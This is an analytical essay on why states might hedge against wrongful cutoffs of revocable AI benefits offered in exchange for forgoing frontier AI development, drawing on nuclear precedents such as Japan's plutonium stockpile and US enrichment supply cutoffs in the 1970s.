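# Hedging Against the Loss of AI Benefits: Why States Keep Latent Capability

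## What a revocable benefit is and why a state would insure against losing it

A revocable benefit is a good or service that its provider can withdraw after the recipient has come to rely on it. In artificial intelligence (AI), examples include remote access to a company's best models and computing time in a foreign data center. Several researchers have proposed that the countries leading in AI offer such benefits to states that give up training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Those states would still share in what the models make possible. No such agreement exists yet, but nuclear suppliers have made similar deals since the 1950s, trading reactors, fuel and military protection for promises not to build weapons.

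The recipient of such a bargain may keep its promise and still lose the benefit, which is a wrongful cutoff. It can insure itself by keeping enough people, equipment and materials at home to manage without the provider or to build the technology it gave up. Designers of an AI agreement need to know when fear of a cutoff leads states to insure themselves this way, and whether doing so undoes the restraint that the benefit was meant to secure.

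### The bargain on offer

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal takes its name and logic from President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program, through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. According to Hatz's summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), member states would regulate frontier development at home, share AI's benefits broadly, and jointly restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) lists what the United States could offer a competitor, including money, monitored access to advanced models, defensive technology, protection in war, and seats in discussions about how to develop AI. In return, the competitor might credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights (a model's trained parameters).

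Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced systems. China could comply and get little in return, while the United States kept complete control of a powerful technology. To secure such a large sacrifice, Washington may also have to share power, for instance by handing over model weights or a veto on deployment decisions. The boundary between sharing benefits and sharing power is fuzzy and depends largely on revocability. In Justen's view, even money starts to look like shared power once the sums are very large and the giver cannot take them back.

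Securing a recipient's restraint is only one reason to share AI benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the motives into economic growth for poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's capacity to develop and regulate technology without undue outside control), and the geopolitical interests of the leading AI states. Sharing in exchange for restraint belongs with the geopolitical motives, since access then depends on the recipient's conduct.

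These motives conflict over whether the benefit should be revocable. A provider that wants good conduct must be able to withdraw the benefit, or a breach would go unpunished, while a country that wants self-determination needs the benefit to be secure. Dennis and colleagues describe two threats to that security. A leading state could renege, leaving a recipient that had planned around the benefit more vulnerable than before. Or it could wait until the recipient's economy and public services depend on its models, then threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopts certain policies. They add that the record of foreign aid gives potential recipients reason for skepticism, since only a handful of countries have met the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

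A change of government or a security scare in the provider's country could also lead to a wrongful cutoff, even without malice. States already have a case to consider in the June 2026 suspension of models made by the American developer Anthropic, although it did not involve a bargain over restraint.

### Which benefits a provider can take back

Some benefits are easier to revoke than others. Justen notes that a provider can cut off access through an API, where users send requests to a model on the provider's servers, at any time, but may struggle to recover money it has given. Dennis and colleagues note that some modes of access make recall practically impossible once AI capabilities have spread widely. Hosted data centers and licensed chips fall somewhere in between, and it is reasonable to judge how revocable they are by who holds the hardware and what it needs from the provider to keep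 running.

| Benefit, most revocable first | What the provider can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model access | The whole service, at once | Its own data and the skills of its users |
| Hosted data centers | Computing time, operating staff, software | At most the building and power supply, if the site is on its soil |
| Licensed chips | New deliveries, repairs, updates | Working chips, until they fail or fall behind |
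| Money | Future installments | Whatever has already arrived |
| Transferred model weights | Later versions | A working copy, for good |

Contract terms can change a benefit's place in the table. For example, annual payments are more revocable than a lump sum. If a foreign company runs a data center on the recipient's territory, the company can easily switch it off but can't easily remove it, so a desperate recipient could seize it. Chips would move up the table if manufacturers built remote controls into them, but Dennis and colleagues think this option needs substantial research before anyone can call it feasible.

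Justen observes that revocable benefits "require more credibility." The provider can end remote access the day after a breach, which makes the arrangement attractive to the provider but worrying to the recipient. Justen's suggestions for earning trust include a record of kept promises, international oversight and resources in escrow. Justen also suggests proceeding in small, reversible steps. China, as the restrained party, could halt its frontier program without fully dismantling it, keeping enough capability in reserve to restart if the United States broke the deal.

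### Latency and hedging

The vocabulary for that reserve comes from research on nuclear weapons. Sagan, in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), treats latency as the time a state would need to build a weapon from its current level of technology, if it chose to. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, lists the components of latency as technologies, facilities, materials and expertise, including the tacit knowledge that people acquire only by doing the work.

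Latency is easy to confuse with general industrial strength. Sagan cites a data set that scored countries on indicators such as nitric acid production, car manufacturing and experience with research reactors. For 2001, it rated Trinidad and Tobago's latency higher than that of North Korea, which tested a weapon five years later. The scoring did not treat the scarce ingredient, enriched uranium or plutonium, as a requirement. A 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had sorted countries by access to that material. It estimated that a first weapon would take about one year for countries that had the material, four years for those with only a reactor and its spent fuel, and six or more for the rest. Sagan finds these estimates too dependent on American experience, and suspects that no general measure of latency is possible, because politics and organizational competence also affect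 the pace. Scarce inputs still matter, however. Hatz reports that AI proposals modeled on nuclear controls focus on advanced chips, much as nuclear controls focus on fissile material. A country's breakout time, the time from deciding to abandon restraint to having the capability it had forgone, will depend heavily on how many of these chips it can obtain.

A state is hedging only if it keeps its latent capability intentionally. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), defined nuclear hedging as a strategy of maintaining, "or at least appearing to maintain," the option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years using domestic technical capacity. Intent is difficult to establish from outside. Kurosaki, who quotes that definition in *Nuclear energy and nuclear-weapon potential*, concludes that Japan did not deliberately develop its latent capability in the 1960s, so its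 plutonium stockpile, often cited as a hedge, is weak evidence of intent on its own.

More recently, Levite and Dalton (2026) draw sharper distinctions in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*. They use "latency" only for capability that accumulates unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programs, and "hedging" for deliberately creating an option. A "threshold" state has gone further and could have a nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Sagan's looser usage suits AI agreements better because an inspector can count chips and engineers but cannot see why a government keeps them. In his usage, latency is the capability, whatever the reason for it, and hedging is the decision to keep or build that capability as insurance.

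Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* describes a kind of hedging very close to the AI problem, in which the revocable benefit is a great power's formal security guarantee. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, Narang predicts that a state under acute threat that has such a guarantee will practice "insurance hedging," forgoing weapons now but shortening the path to them in case its security situation changes.

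Hedges against losing AI differ in what they would restore. A substitution hedge keeps services running after a cutoff, which is all that hospitals and tax offices need. For example, a government might store open-weight models and run them on domestic chips. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, so the developer cannot switch off existing copies. A breakout hedge is a state's own capacity to train frontier models, which the agreement forbids.

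Substitution hedges and breakout hedges use the same equipment. Advanced chips can run existing models or train new ones, so a large enough substitution hedge is also part of a breakout hedge. Providers have some ways to allow the first without the second. Justen suggests monitored computing that permits only the use of existing models, or chips that allow only certain kinds of training run. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies classify the work their customers run. But these checks depend on the provider's control of the hardware, and a state that hedges against the provider is trying to escape that control.

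### When the insurance pays

Let p be the chance in a given year of a wrongful cutoff, L the loss that the cutoff would cause, s the share of that loss that a hedge would avoid, and c the yearly cost of the hedge. If the cutoff comes, the hedge saves s × L. Its expected saving in any year is therefore p × s × L, and the hedge pays when

p × s × L > c

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a cutoff would cost a country $50 billion, and a hedge costing $1 billion a year would avoid 40% of that loss. The hedge would save $20 billion in a cutoff, so it is worth buying if p, the annual probability of a wrongful cutoff, exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A government that expects a wrongful cutoff once in thirty years should therefore go without the hedge, while one that expects it once in ten years would spend $1 billion a year to save an average of $2 billion a year.

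A revocable benefit can be cut off, but whether the probability of a cutoff, p, is 1% or 10% depends on the provider's politics and record. Justen thinks the record could eventually stop counting for much, because a leading state might come to hold AI so powerful that it could break nearly any commitment with little consequence. Other states might then refuse deals they would otherwise like. Even the belief that a state will gain such AI would raise p.

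The 5% figure is probably too high as a guide to behavior, because it assumes a government that cares only about averages. Most governments would pay extra to avoid a disaster, as householders do when they insure against fire. A domestic AI industry also brings jobs and leverage. Justen worries that states expecting payment for slowing down might first speed up, to have more to sell. But s may be smaller than planners hope, since a reserve that takes a year to bring into service does nothing to reduce the first year's losses.

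### What the insurance does to restraint

The hedge softens a cutoff, whatever its cause. A state that loses the benefit as punishment for breaking the agreement can draw on the same reserve as a state that kept its word and was cut off anyway.

In the same example, suppose the provider punishes a breach with probability 0.8. Without a hedge, the expected penalty is 0.8 × $50 billion, or $40 billion. With the hedge, losing the benefit costs the state only $30 billion, so the expected penalty falls to $24 billion. A breach worth $30 billion to the state would therefore lose it $10 billion on average without the hedge, but gain it $6 billion with the hedge. The hedge creates this incentive even if the state acquired it in good faith as insurance.

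The demand for insurance depends on p, the risk of a wrongful cutoff, while deterrence depends on q, the probability of a cutoff after a real breach. A provider that never abandons a compliant recipient and reliably cuts off one that breaches gives others little reason to hedge and good reason to comply. An erratic provider has the opposite effect. Wrongful cutoffs also weaken deterrence, because a compliant state already faces the risk p, so a breach raises its chance of losing the benefit by only q − p. With p at 5%, the unhedged penalty is $37.5 billion, rather than the $40 billion calculated by ignoring p.

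It is doubtful how far a provider can change p and q separately. Acting on thin evidence will catch more cheats but also cut off more innocent recipients, while waiting for proof lowers both numbers. Only better verification improves this trade-off, but Hatz lists AI's digital, hard-to-detect nature among the standard objections to the nuclear comparison.

A more generous benefit does not get around the problem, because L appears in both calculations. Doubling it to $100 billion doubles the penalty for a breach, but it also halves the risk at which insurance pays, to 2.5%. Consider a recipient that puts p at 3%. With L at $50 billion it does not hedge, and it faces the full $40 billion penalty. As the benefit grows, the hedge starts to pay when L passes about $83 billion, and at that point the expected penalty drops from $67 billion to $40 billion. The provider has enlarged the benefit by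 two-thirds and bought no additional deterrence. (This holds the hedge's cost and its share of the loss fixed. A bigger benefit would probably cost more to insure, which would delay the drop.)

The arithmetic so far covers only substitution, which lowers the penalty for a breach. Breakout capacity also raises the value of a breach, because a state with chips and trained staff in place would have its frontier model sooner, perhaps before the provider noticed. Suppose a breach is worth $20 billion to a state that would have to start from nothing. A substitution hedge still leaves that state deterred, because the penalty is $24 billion. If breakout capacity raises the value of the breach to $30 billion, the same penalty no longer deters it.

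## Japan's plutonium and American consent rights

Japan owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium that reprocessing plants have separated from spent reactor fuel. This plutonium can fuel reactors or be used in nuclear weapons. Japan is the only country with a civilian reprocessing program but no nuclear weapons, which is why it appears so often in the literature on hedging.

The United States gives Japan military protection and permission to reprocess nuclear fuel of American origin, and it could withdraw either. The protection includes extended deterrence, the promise to use American nuclear weapons in Japan's defense. Japan has forgone nuclear weapons of its own. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country, and parliament endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971. Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation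 Treaty in 1976.

### From Tokai to the 2018 pledge

A consent right lets a supplier of nuclear fuel decide what the buyer may do with the fuel after using it. Most of Japan's early power reactors ran on uranium that the United States had enriched. Under a 1968 cooperation agreement, Japan could reprocess that fuel only after both governments had determined that inspectors could effectively safeguard the work. Although the United States had not built or paid for Japan's reprocessing plant, it could idle the plant by withholding its determination.

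At first, the American and Japanese governments both favored reprocessing. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the cabinet, followed the American lead when it made reprocessing a goal in its first long-term plan in 1956 (Acton 2015, *Wagging the Plutonium Dog*). But in April 1977, as the United States was tightening nuclear supply more broadly, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing at home and pressed other countries to hold back too. Japan was about to start up a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo, using American-origin fuel.

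Japanese negotiators argued that a country with so little oil and uranium had to reuse its nuclear fuel, and they objected to stricter treatment than Western Europe received. That September, the two governments agreed that Japan could process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel at Tokai over two years. In exchange, Japan put off building a plant to convert the plutonium for use in fuel and joined studies of ways to avoid producing pure plutonium. Its reprocessing plants now store plutonium as a powder mixed with uranium.

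The United States had given way on the pilot plant at Tokai but kept its leverage, because Japan had to ask for each extension. An industrial plant takes decades to build and pay off, and Japan's utilities would probably not have paid for one on the strength of two-year permits. In a new agreement in 1988, the United States consented in advance, for 30 years, to reprocessing at listed facilities and to the use of the resulting plutonium. It could suspend this consent only in exceptional circumstances, such as a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. The license application for an industrial plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island, followed in 1989.

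The agreement's 30-year term ended in July 2018. The agreement continued automatically, but either government can now end it on six months' notice. This made American consent, which had been close to irrevocable during the term, fairly easy to withdraw, at least on paper.

Two weeks later, on July 31, the Atomic Energy Commission declared that Japan would reduce its plutonium stock, then about 47 tonnes, and not let it exceed that level. Kuperman and Acharya (2018), in *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy*, attribute the move to American diplomatic pressure and the expiry of the first term. Washington obtained this new promise of restraint around the time its consent became revocable again, though the timing cannot show how much the change in terms contributed. The promise is also loose, because Japan made it as a statement of national policy, outside the agreement, and set no deadline or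 target below the ceiling.

### Where the plutonium is

*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives Japan's plutonium stock at the end of 2025. The last column divides that stock by 8 kg, the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses as a yardstick for one weapon.

| Location | End of 2017 (tonnes) | End of 2025 (tonnes) | 8 kg quantities, end of 2025 |
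|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10.5 | 9.9 | about 1,240 |
| Britain | 21.2 | 21.7 | about 2,710 |
| France | 15.5 | 12.8 | about 1,600 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 47.3 | 44.4 | about 5,550 |

Japan's total stock of separated plutonium has fallen by 2.9 tonnes, or about 6%, in eight years, but the decline has stopped for now. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025) reports that Japan's reactors consumed none in 2024. They consumed none in 2025 either. The amount held in Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes during 2025 because 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as finished fuel for the Takahama power station, while the total stayed flat.

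Within Japan, 3.8 tonnes of plutonium are at reprocessing plants and 3.9 tonnes at a fuel fabrication facility. Another 1.7 tonnes are in fresh fuel at commercial power stations, and fast reactors and research sites hold the remaining half-tonne. Some of this has little prospect of use. Chubu Electric owns 213 kg in fresh fuel, but in September 2026 it withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after a scandal over falsified earthquake data, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. In its *Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026), the state-run Japan Atomic Energy Agency forecasts no use of its 3.6 tonnes through March 2029. It plans to burn the material in Joyo, an experimental reactor that has been out of operation since 2007. In April 2026 the agency postponed Joyo's restart for a second time, as Jiji Press reported in *JAEA Postpones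 Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*. At the planned 0.1 tonnes a year, Joyo would take 36 years to use the agency's plutonium.

Outsiders can now follow these holdings less closely. In *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of Dec. 31, 2024)*, Matsukubo complains that the government used to give details for each facility and process but now merges the research agency's holdings with those of Rokkasho's operator.

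Rokkasho could soon add to the stock. Its design capacity is about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or a thousand of the IAEA's 8 kg quantities. The operator hoped to open it in March 2016 and later planned commercial operation for 2021. The current target for completion is March 2027, but the earlier delays are a reason to treat any date with caution. The operator made progress in June 2026, when it finished presenting its case in the regulator's review, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026).

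In its March 2026 review of the industry's plans, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected Rokkasho to separate up to 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027 and up to 1.4 tonnes in the next. Takahama would use about 0.7 tonnes in both the current fiscal year and the following one, and none in the third. Japan's total stock would reach at most 45.0 tonnes by March 2029, still within the 2018 ceiling. If no more fuel arrived from France, the amount held in Japan would return to its 2017 level of about 10.5 tonnes.

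The commission describes the increase as temporary. New plutonium takes about four years to be made into fuel and reach a power station, and the fabrication plant next to Rokkasho will not start making fuel until fiscal 2030. Using up the plutonium after that will be harder. Kuperman and Acharya calculated in 2018 that the three reactors then able to burn plutonium fuel could together use 1.5 tonnes a year. Four such reactors were operating by early 2026. Unless many more join them, Japan can keep its pledge only by running Rokkasho far below capacity.

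### From tonnes to weapons

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. By that measure, Japan owns enough for about 5,550 weapons. This figure is useful as a warning about the size of the stockpile, but it does not reliably predict what Japan could build.

The plutonium's location makes the largest difference, because Britain and France hold 78% of the stock and would be unlikely to ship it to a Japan that had decided to build a bomb. A Japanese breakout would have to start from the 9.9 tonnes held in Japan, or about 1,240 significant quantities.

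Japan's plutonium is reactor-grade, with only about 67% fissile isotopes, while weapons designers prefer more than 90% plutonium-239. The other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons, which complicate the design and can set off the chain reaction too early. Kuperman and Acharya argue that reactor-grade plutonium can still make reliable weapons, and the IAEA uses the same 8 kg "significant quantity" for it as for weapons-grade plutonium. Using reactor-grade plutonium would probably delay a first design more than it would reduce the number of weapons Japan could eventually make.

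Japan would also have to turn powder and fuel assemblies into metal, a step for which the IAEA's planning figure is one to three weeks. It would then have to design a warhead and build the rest of it. Japan has never tested a nuclear weapon, and it would need missiles or aircraft able to carry one. Wohlstetter's one-year estimate covers a first weapon, not a deployed force.

Inspectors monitor the stock throughout, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities during 2025. Acton calls Japan's compliance exemplary but points out that safeguards are meant to detect diversion and cannot prevent it. A large stock leaves other governments less time to respond after inspectors report a suspected diversion.

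Converting the stockpile into a number of weapons also misleads anyone inferring intent from its size. A hundred weapons would take 800 kg of plutonium, less than a tenth of what Japan keeps at home. Beyond the first tonne or so, more plutonium adds little to a breakout option, so a government that wanted only a hedge could have stopped accumulating it decades ago.

### Does Japan hedge?

Levite's 2002 article presented Japan as the most salient example of nuclear hedging. He counts the mere appearance of a weapons option as hedging, so his argument does not depend on finding a secret weapons plan in Tokyo. Albessard (2022), in *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, goes further, arguing that Tokyo cultivates its latent capability and uses it as leverage to restrain China and North Korea and to push Washington into firmer guarantees. He cites former Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's statement that the constitution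 does not prohibit defensive nuclear weapons, and notes that members of Abe's entourage have called for hedging. He also points to Japan's space program, which has a growing role in national security and could help the country develop missiles.

Older documents give this view some support. In 1969, planners in Japan's Foreign Ministry recommended that the country go without nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. This closely matches the definition of hedging, although the planners' paper did not bind the cabinet.

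Llewelyn Hughes, in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)* (2007), found little evidence that Japan had a coherent hedging strategy. Jacques Hymans, in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), offers a reason for this. Ministries, utilities, local governments and other bodies can each block a change in nuclear policy, which protects programs that have lost their purpose but would also hinder any attempt to turn them to military use.

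The history of the stockpile fits the skeptics' account well. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission chose reprocessing eight years before China's first nuclear test. Kuperman and Acharya trace the surplus to plans for fast breeder reactors, which would have turned more of the world's uranium into usable fuel. The government expected to run them commercially as early as 1985, and Japan spent $17 billion on them between 1974 and 2011. A sodium leak and fire shut down the prototype, Monju, in 1995, and the government decided to scrap it in 2016.

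The fallback was mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that ordinary reactors can burn. Japan planned to use 96 tonnes of plutonium this way between 1997 and 2017. Then a British supplier falsified its quality checks, voters in the village of Kariwa rejected the fuel in a referendum, and Tokyo Electric admitted to concealing inspection data. Commercial use began only in 2009, and the Fukushima accident interrupted it two years later. By mid-2018, Japanese power reactors had burned fuel containing about 3.4 tonnes of plutonium. Meanwhile, British and French plants kept separating plutonium under contracts that Japan's utilities had signed in the 1970s and 1980s.

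Japan's government defends continued reprocessing on grounds of energy security. A government white paper of June 2026 presented the fuel cycle as a way to rely less on foreign resources amid concern about the Middle East, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan White Paper Highlights Importance of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026). On that reasoning, reprocessing is a substitution hedge, because it would supply fuel if imports failed. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission estimates that 1,000 kg of spent fuel yields about 230 kg of new fuel, while Kuperman and Acharya put the cost of MOX fuel at nine times that of ordinary uranium fuel. Storing extra uranium would surely be a simpler way to prepare for an interruption. Still, the weakness of the energy argument does not prove a hidden military motive, because governments often persist with bad investments.

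Acton attributes this persistence to local politics. The national government had already abandoned several development schemes in Aomori, the prefecture that contains Rokkasho, starting with a sugar-beet venture in 1959. The prefecture feared that Tokyo would cancel the reprocessing plant too and leave it with the nuclear waste. In 1995 its governor kept a ship carrying waste from France out of port until Tokyo repeated a promise not to make Aomori a permanent disposal site. In 1998 he obtained a written commitment that if reprocessing became extremely difficult, the operator would take measures including removing the spent fuel stored at Rokkasho. By 2015 almost 3,000 tonnes of it were stored there, and the only place to send it was back to the reactors that had produced it.

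Yoshihiko Noda's government tested these commitments in 2012. Noda wanted to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima, and the Atomic Energy Commission advised ending reprocessing too. Rokkasho's community threatened to send back the spent fuel and to refuse waste that Japan had contracted to accept from abroad. Noda gave way and supported reprocessing, while still proposing to close the reactors that would burn its plutonium. According to Acton, Rokkasho's threats forced the retreat without anyone needing to invoke a weapons option.

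The by-product explanation therefore fits the stock as a whole better, because the energy program explains its size and its presence in Europe, which hedging does not. The evidence for Albessard's thesis is mostly about how politicians talk. To show that the plutonium gave Japan leverage, one would want a case in which Washington strengthened its guarantee because of it. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that some Japanese officials have valued the option and that their attitude may have made it easier to keep an unprofitable program going. Japan certainly has latency in Sagan's sense, but it has not been proven to hedge.

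Japan's plutonium stockpile can prompt other states to build a hedge even if nobody intended it as one. Acton thinks the stockpile has no military purpose, but that China's complaints about it probably reflect real concern as well as opportunism. According to Kuperman and Acharya, China and both Koreas have cited the stockpile to justify starting or expanding their own reprocessing.

### Losing consent and losing protection

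Whatever the reason for the plutonium, its value as insurance depends on which American benefit Japan might lose.

If Washington withdrew its consent to reprocessing, Rokkasho would have to stop work on American-origin fuel, and Aomori could invoke the 1998 undertaking to demand that the operator take the spent fuel away. Power stations short of storage space might have to shut down. The existing plutonium would help little. The finished fuel that Kansai Electric holds for Takahama contains 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, about two years' supply for one power station at the planned rate. A government worried about this loss would do better to build storage for spent fuel, which Acton recommends for other reasons.

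If Japan no longer trusted the American guarantee of military protection, it could use its plutonium, the scarce ingredient in a breakout hedge, to build its own deterrent. Japanese officials could start worrying about that guarantee even if Washington did not renounce the alliance. Albessard describes a constant fear that extended deterrence will not suffice, and thinks that President Obama's aim of reducing the role of nuclear weapons may have raised concern in Tokyo. During his campaign, Joe Biden supported a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which would also have reduced their role.

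If Japan used its plutonium to build a bomb, it would probably lose access to imported nuclear fuel. American law requires nuclear cooperation agreements like Japan's to let the United States demand the return of supplied material, and of plutonium made from it, if the partner tests a nuclear device or abandons IAEA safeguards. Other suppliers would very likely stop selling uranium to Japan as well. By early 2026 Japan had restarted 15 reactors since Fukushima, all of which need imported fuel. The plutonium is therefore less valuable as insurance, because a bomb program would put at risk the energy supply that reprocessing was meant to secure.

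Japan has responded to the risk of losing American consent for its fuel cycle mainly by bargaining for firmer terms. It obtained a compromise in 1977 and a 30-year commitment in 1988. After that commitment expired, the consent could be ended on six months' notice, but Japan did not visibly stockpile plutonium in response, and it holds less at home now than in 2017. This is only a weak test of whether revocability causes hedging, because a close ally may never have expected Washington to give notice, and reactor restarts and shipping schedules also affect how much plutonium Japan holds.

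### The nuclear debate of 2025 and 2026

Doubts about American protection have become more prominent since Sanae Takaichi took office as prime minister in October 2025. According to an August 2026 Okaz report, *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة*, she wrote in a 2024 book that Japan should keep its bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons. But she thought that strictly observing the ban on allowing them into the country was unrealistic because Japan expects the United States to defend it with such weapons, and that doing so could become an obstacle in an extreme crisis.

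Takaichi's government set out to revise Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026. In January, Jiji Press' *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles* reported that the ruling coalition might reconsider the principles as part of that work, despite opposition from some in the government. At Hiroshima in August, Takaichi said her administration "firmly maintains as a policy direction" all three principles, but she would not comment on a review, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*. On October 14 she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about how the documents should word them, as translated in Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

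Kawasaki (2026) criticizes the revision in *非核三原則と原潜*, but notes that Takaichi has ruled out both Japanese nuclear weapons and nuclear sharing, in which allies help to deliver American ones. He sees the remaining question as whether American ships carrying nuclear weapons may call at Japanese ports. In 2010, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada told parliament that if Japan's safety depended on a temporary port call in an emergency, the government of the day would have to stake its fate on the decision and explain it to the public.

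By early December 2026 the government was considering writing Okada's answer into the National Security Strategy while keeping the three principles, according to Segye Ilbo's *'核금지' 빗장 풀고 군비 증강까지… 갈림길에 선 日 안보정책*. Its junior coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wanted to allow such port calls in peacetime too. But the government's expert panel put the proposed change only in a note in its draft, and several members at a meeting of the ruling party's security committee urged caution about an exception, according to Japanese television reports cited in China News Service's *日本推动修订"安保三文件"引批评* (2026). The cabinet planned to settle the text later in December.

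Revising the third principle would bring American weapons closer while keeping the bans on Japanese ones. A government that feared abandonment might reasonably prefer this to activating its own latent capability, because it would make the American guarantee more credible without putting Japan's fuel supply at risk. But it would not help Japan if the United States had already withdrawn its protection.

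The same revision could also add to Japan's latent capability through nuclear-powered submarines. The government and ruling parties were considering a commitment to study them, and supporters want them for longer patrols against China's growing navy. The government would first have to reconcile the submarines with the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. A submarine program would train engineers in military reactor work, though it would not give Japan a warhead. Neighboring states would have to judge the purpose of another Japanese capability from outside.

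## American nuclear supply cutoffs in the 1970s: Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea

While Japan was bargaining over Tokai, four other governments were learning how far they could rely on American nuclear supply. Argentina and Brazil responded to American restrictions by building uranium enrichment plants outside international inspection. South Korea and Taiwan wanted plants to separate plutonium but gave them up under American pressure, although scientists in both places later did more work that could have helped a weapons program.

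### How the United States closed its order book

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7% to 2 or 3%, while weapons need more than 90%. In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency, owned the three US enrichment plants.

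In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran out of capacity to enrich uranium for new customers. It had told customers to sign long-term contracts by June 30 if they wanted first deliveries between mid-1978 and mid-1982. Many countries accelerated their reactor programs after the oil shock of late 1973, and orders surged. By the deadline, signed and pending orders covered fuel for reactors with a combined output of 364,000 megawatts. The AEC's enrichment plants could supply enough for only about 320,000 megawatts, even with changes to how they ran.

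The AEC stopped signing contracts on June 9, but made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had made commitments to them. On August 6 it announced firm contracts for all 15 American requests and 33 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign requests received conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved the recycling of plutonium as reactor fuel, which would reduce the need for enriched uranium. The AEC then stopped taking long-term orders.

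Nixon promised the same day that the United States would supply customers with conditional contracts whatever the regulators decided. But he resigned three days later, and no private company had committed to building the next enrichment plant. Brazil received conditional contracts for its second and third power reactors, Angra 2 and 3, while Taiwan received firm contracts for two of its own. Argentina had no request pending, because its power reactors used natural uranium. GAO warned that customers would look for other suppliers and that the United States could lose the leverage over weapons policy that its dominance had given it.

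Congress added a second shock with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. The law required full-scope safeguards for American reactor and fuel exports to countries without nuclear weapons, meaning international inspection of all a country's nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. After a grace period of up to two years, the requirement also applied to customers whose older agreements had looser terms. South Korea and Taiwan had already accepted such inspections by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Argentina and Brazil had refused to join, so they would lose American supply unless they gave up a position they had held for a decade.

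The two shocks had different causes, which matters for hedging. In 1974 the AEC failed customers, regardless of their conduct, because it had sold more than it could supply. The 1978 Act penalized particular conduct, but the United States had changed the terms after customers already depended on its supply.

### Brazil turns to West Germany

Brazil ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse in 1971, with fuel to come from the AEC. According to *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020), which draws on Brazilian and American records, Brazil's military government took great offense at the August 1974 announcement, even though contracts signed two months earlier had allowed for such a disruption. Nationalists called the announcement a plot to keep Brazil from modernizing.

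That November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger sent a team to ask about Brazil's nuclear intentions. The Brazilians replied that they could not give up fuel technology while the United States thought it legitimate to suspend fuel supplies. They also complained that Egypt and Israel had kept their contracts. The Americans answered that future supply would depend partly on how recipients behaved. The Brazilians found this disingenuous, with some reason, since the AEC had attributed the suspension to a shortage of capacity.

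On June 27, 1975, Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany to buy up to eight reactors and to get help enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) values the deal at about 12 billion Deutschmarks, the largest single export in German history. But it left out gas centrifuges, the enrichment technology Brazil most wanted. West German officials had decided in May 1974 not to export them and did not tell the Brazilians for months, probably because they feared losing the sale. Instead, they offered the jet nozzle, an unproven process that they believed would make it nearly impossible to produce weapons-grade uranium.

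Brazil accepted safeguards on everything derived from German help, including technology as well as equipment, but not on facilities it built independently. The IAEA approved this arrangement in February 1976.

In November 1976, President Ford's administration offered Brazil economic assistance and nuclear fuel if it would forgo German enrichment and reprocessing technology, the most sensitive parts of the deal. Brazilian officials said that canceling would be too difficult politically but that a moratorium might be acceptable. An American emissary went to Brasília in secret in December, and in January 1977 President Ernesto Geisel agreed to further confidential talks. Geisel wanted secrecy because hardliners in his army would have denounced any retreat. Carter, who had campaigned against the German deal, took office that month and adopted a more confrontational policy, and the understanding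 collapsed.

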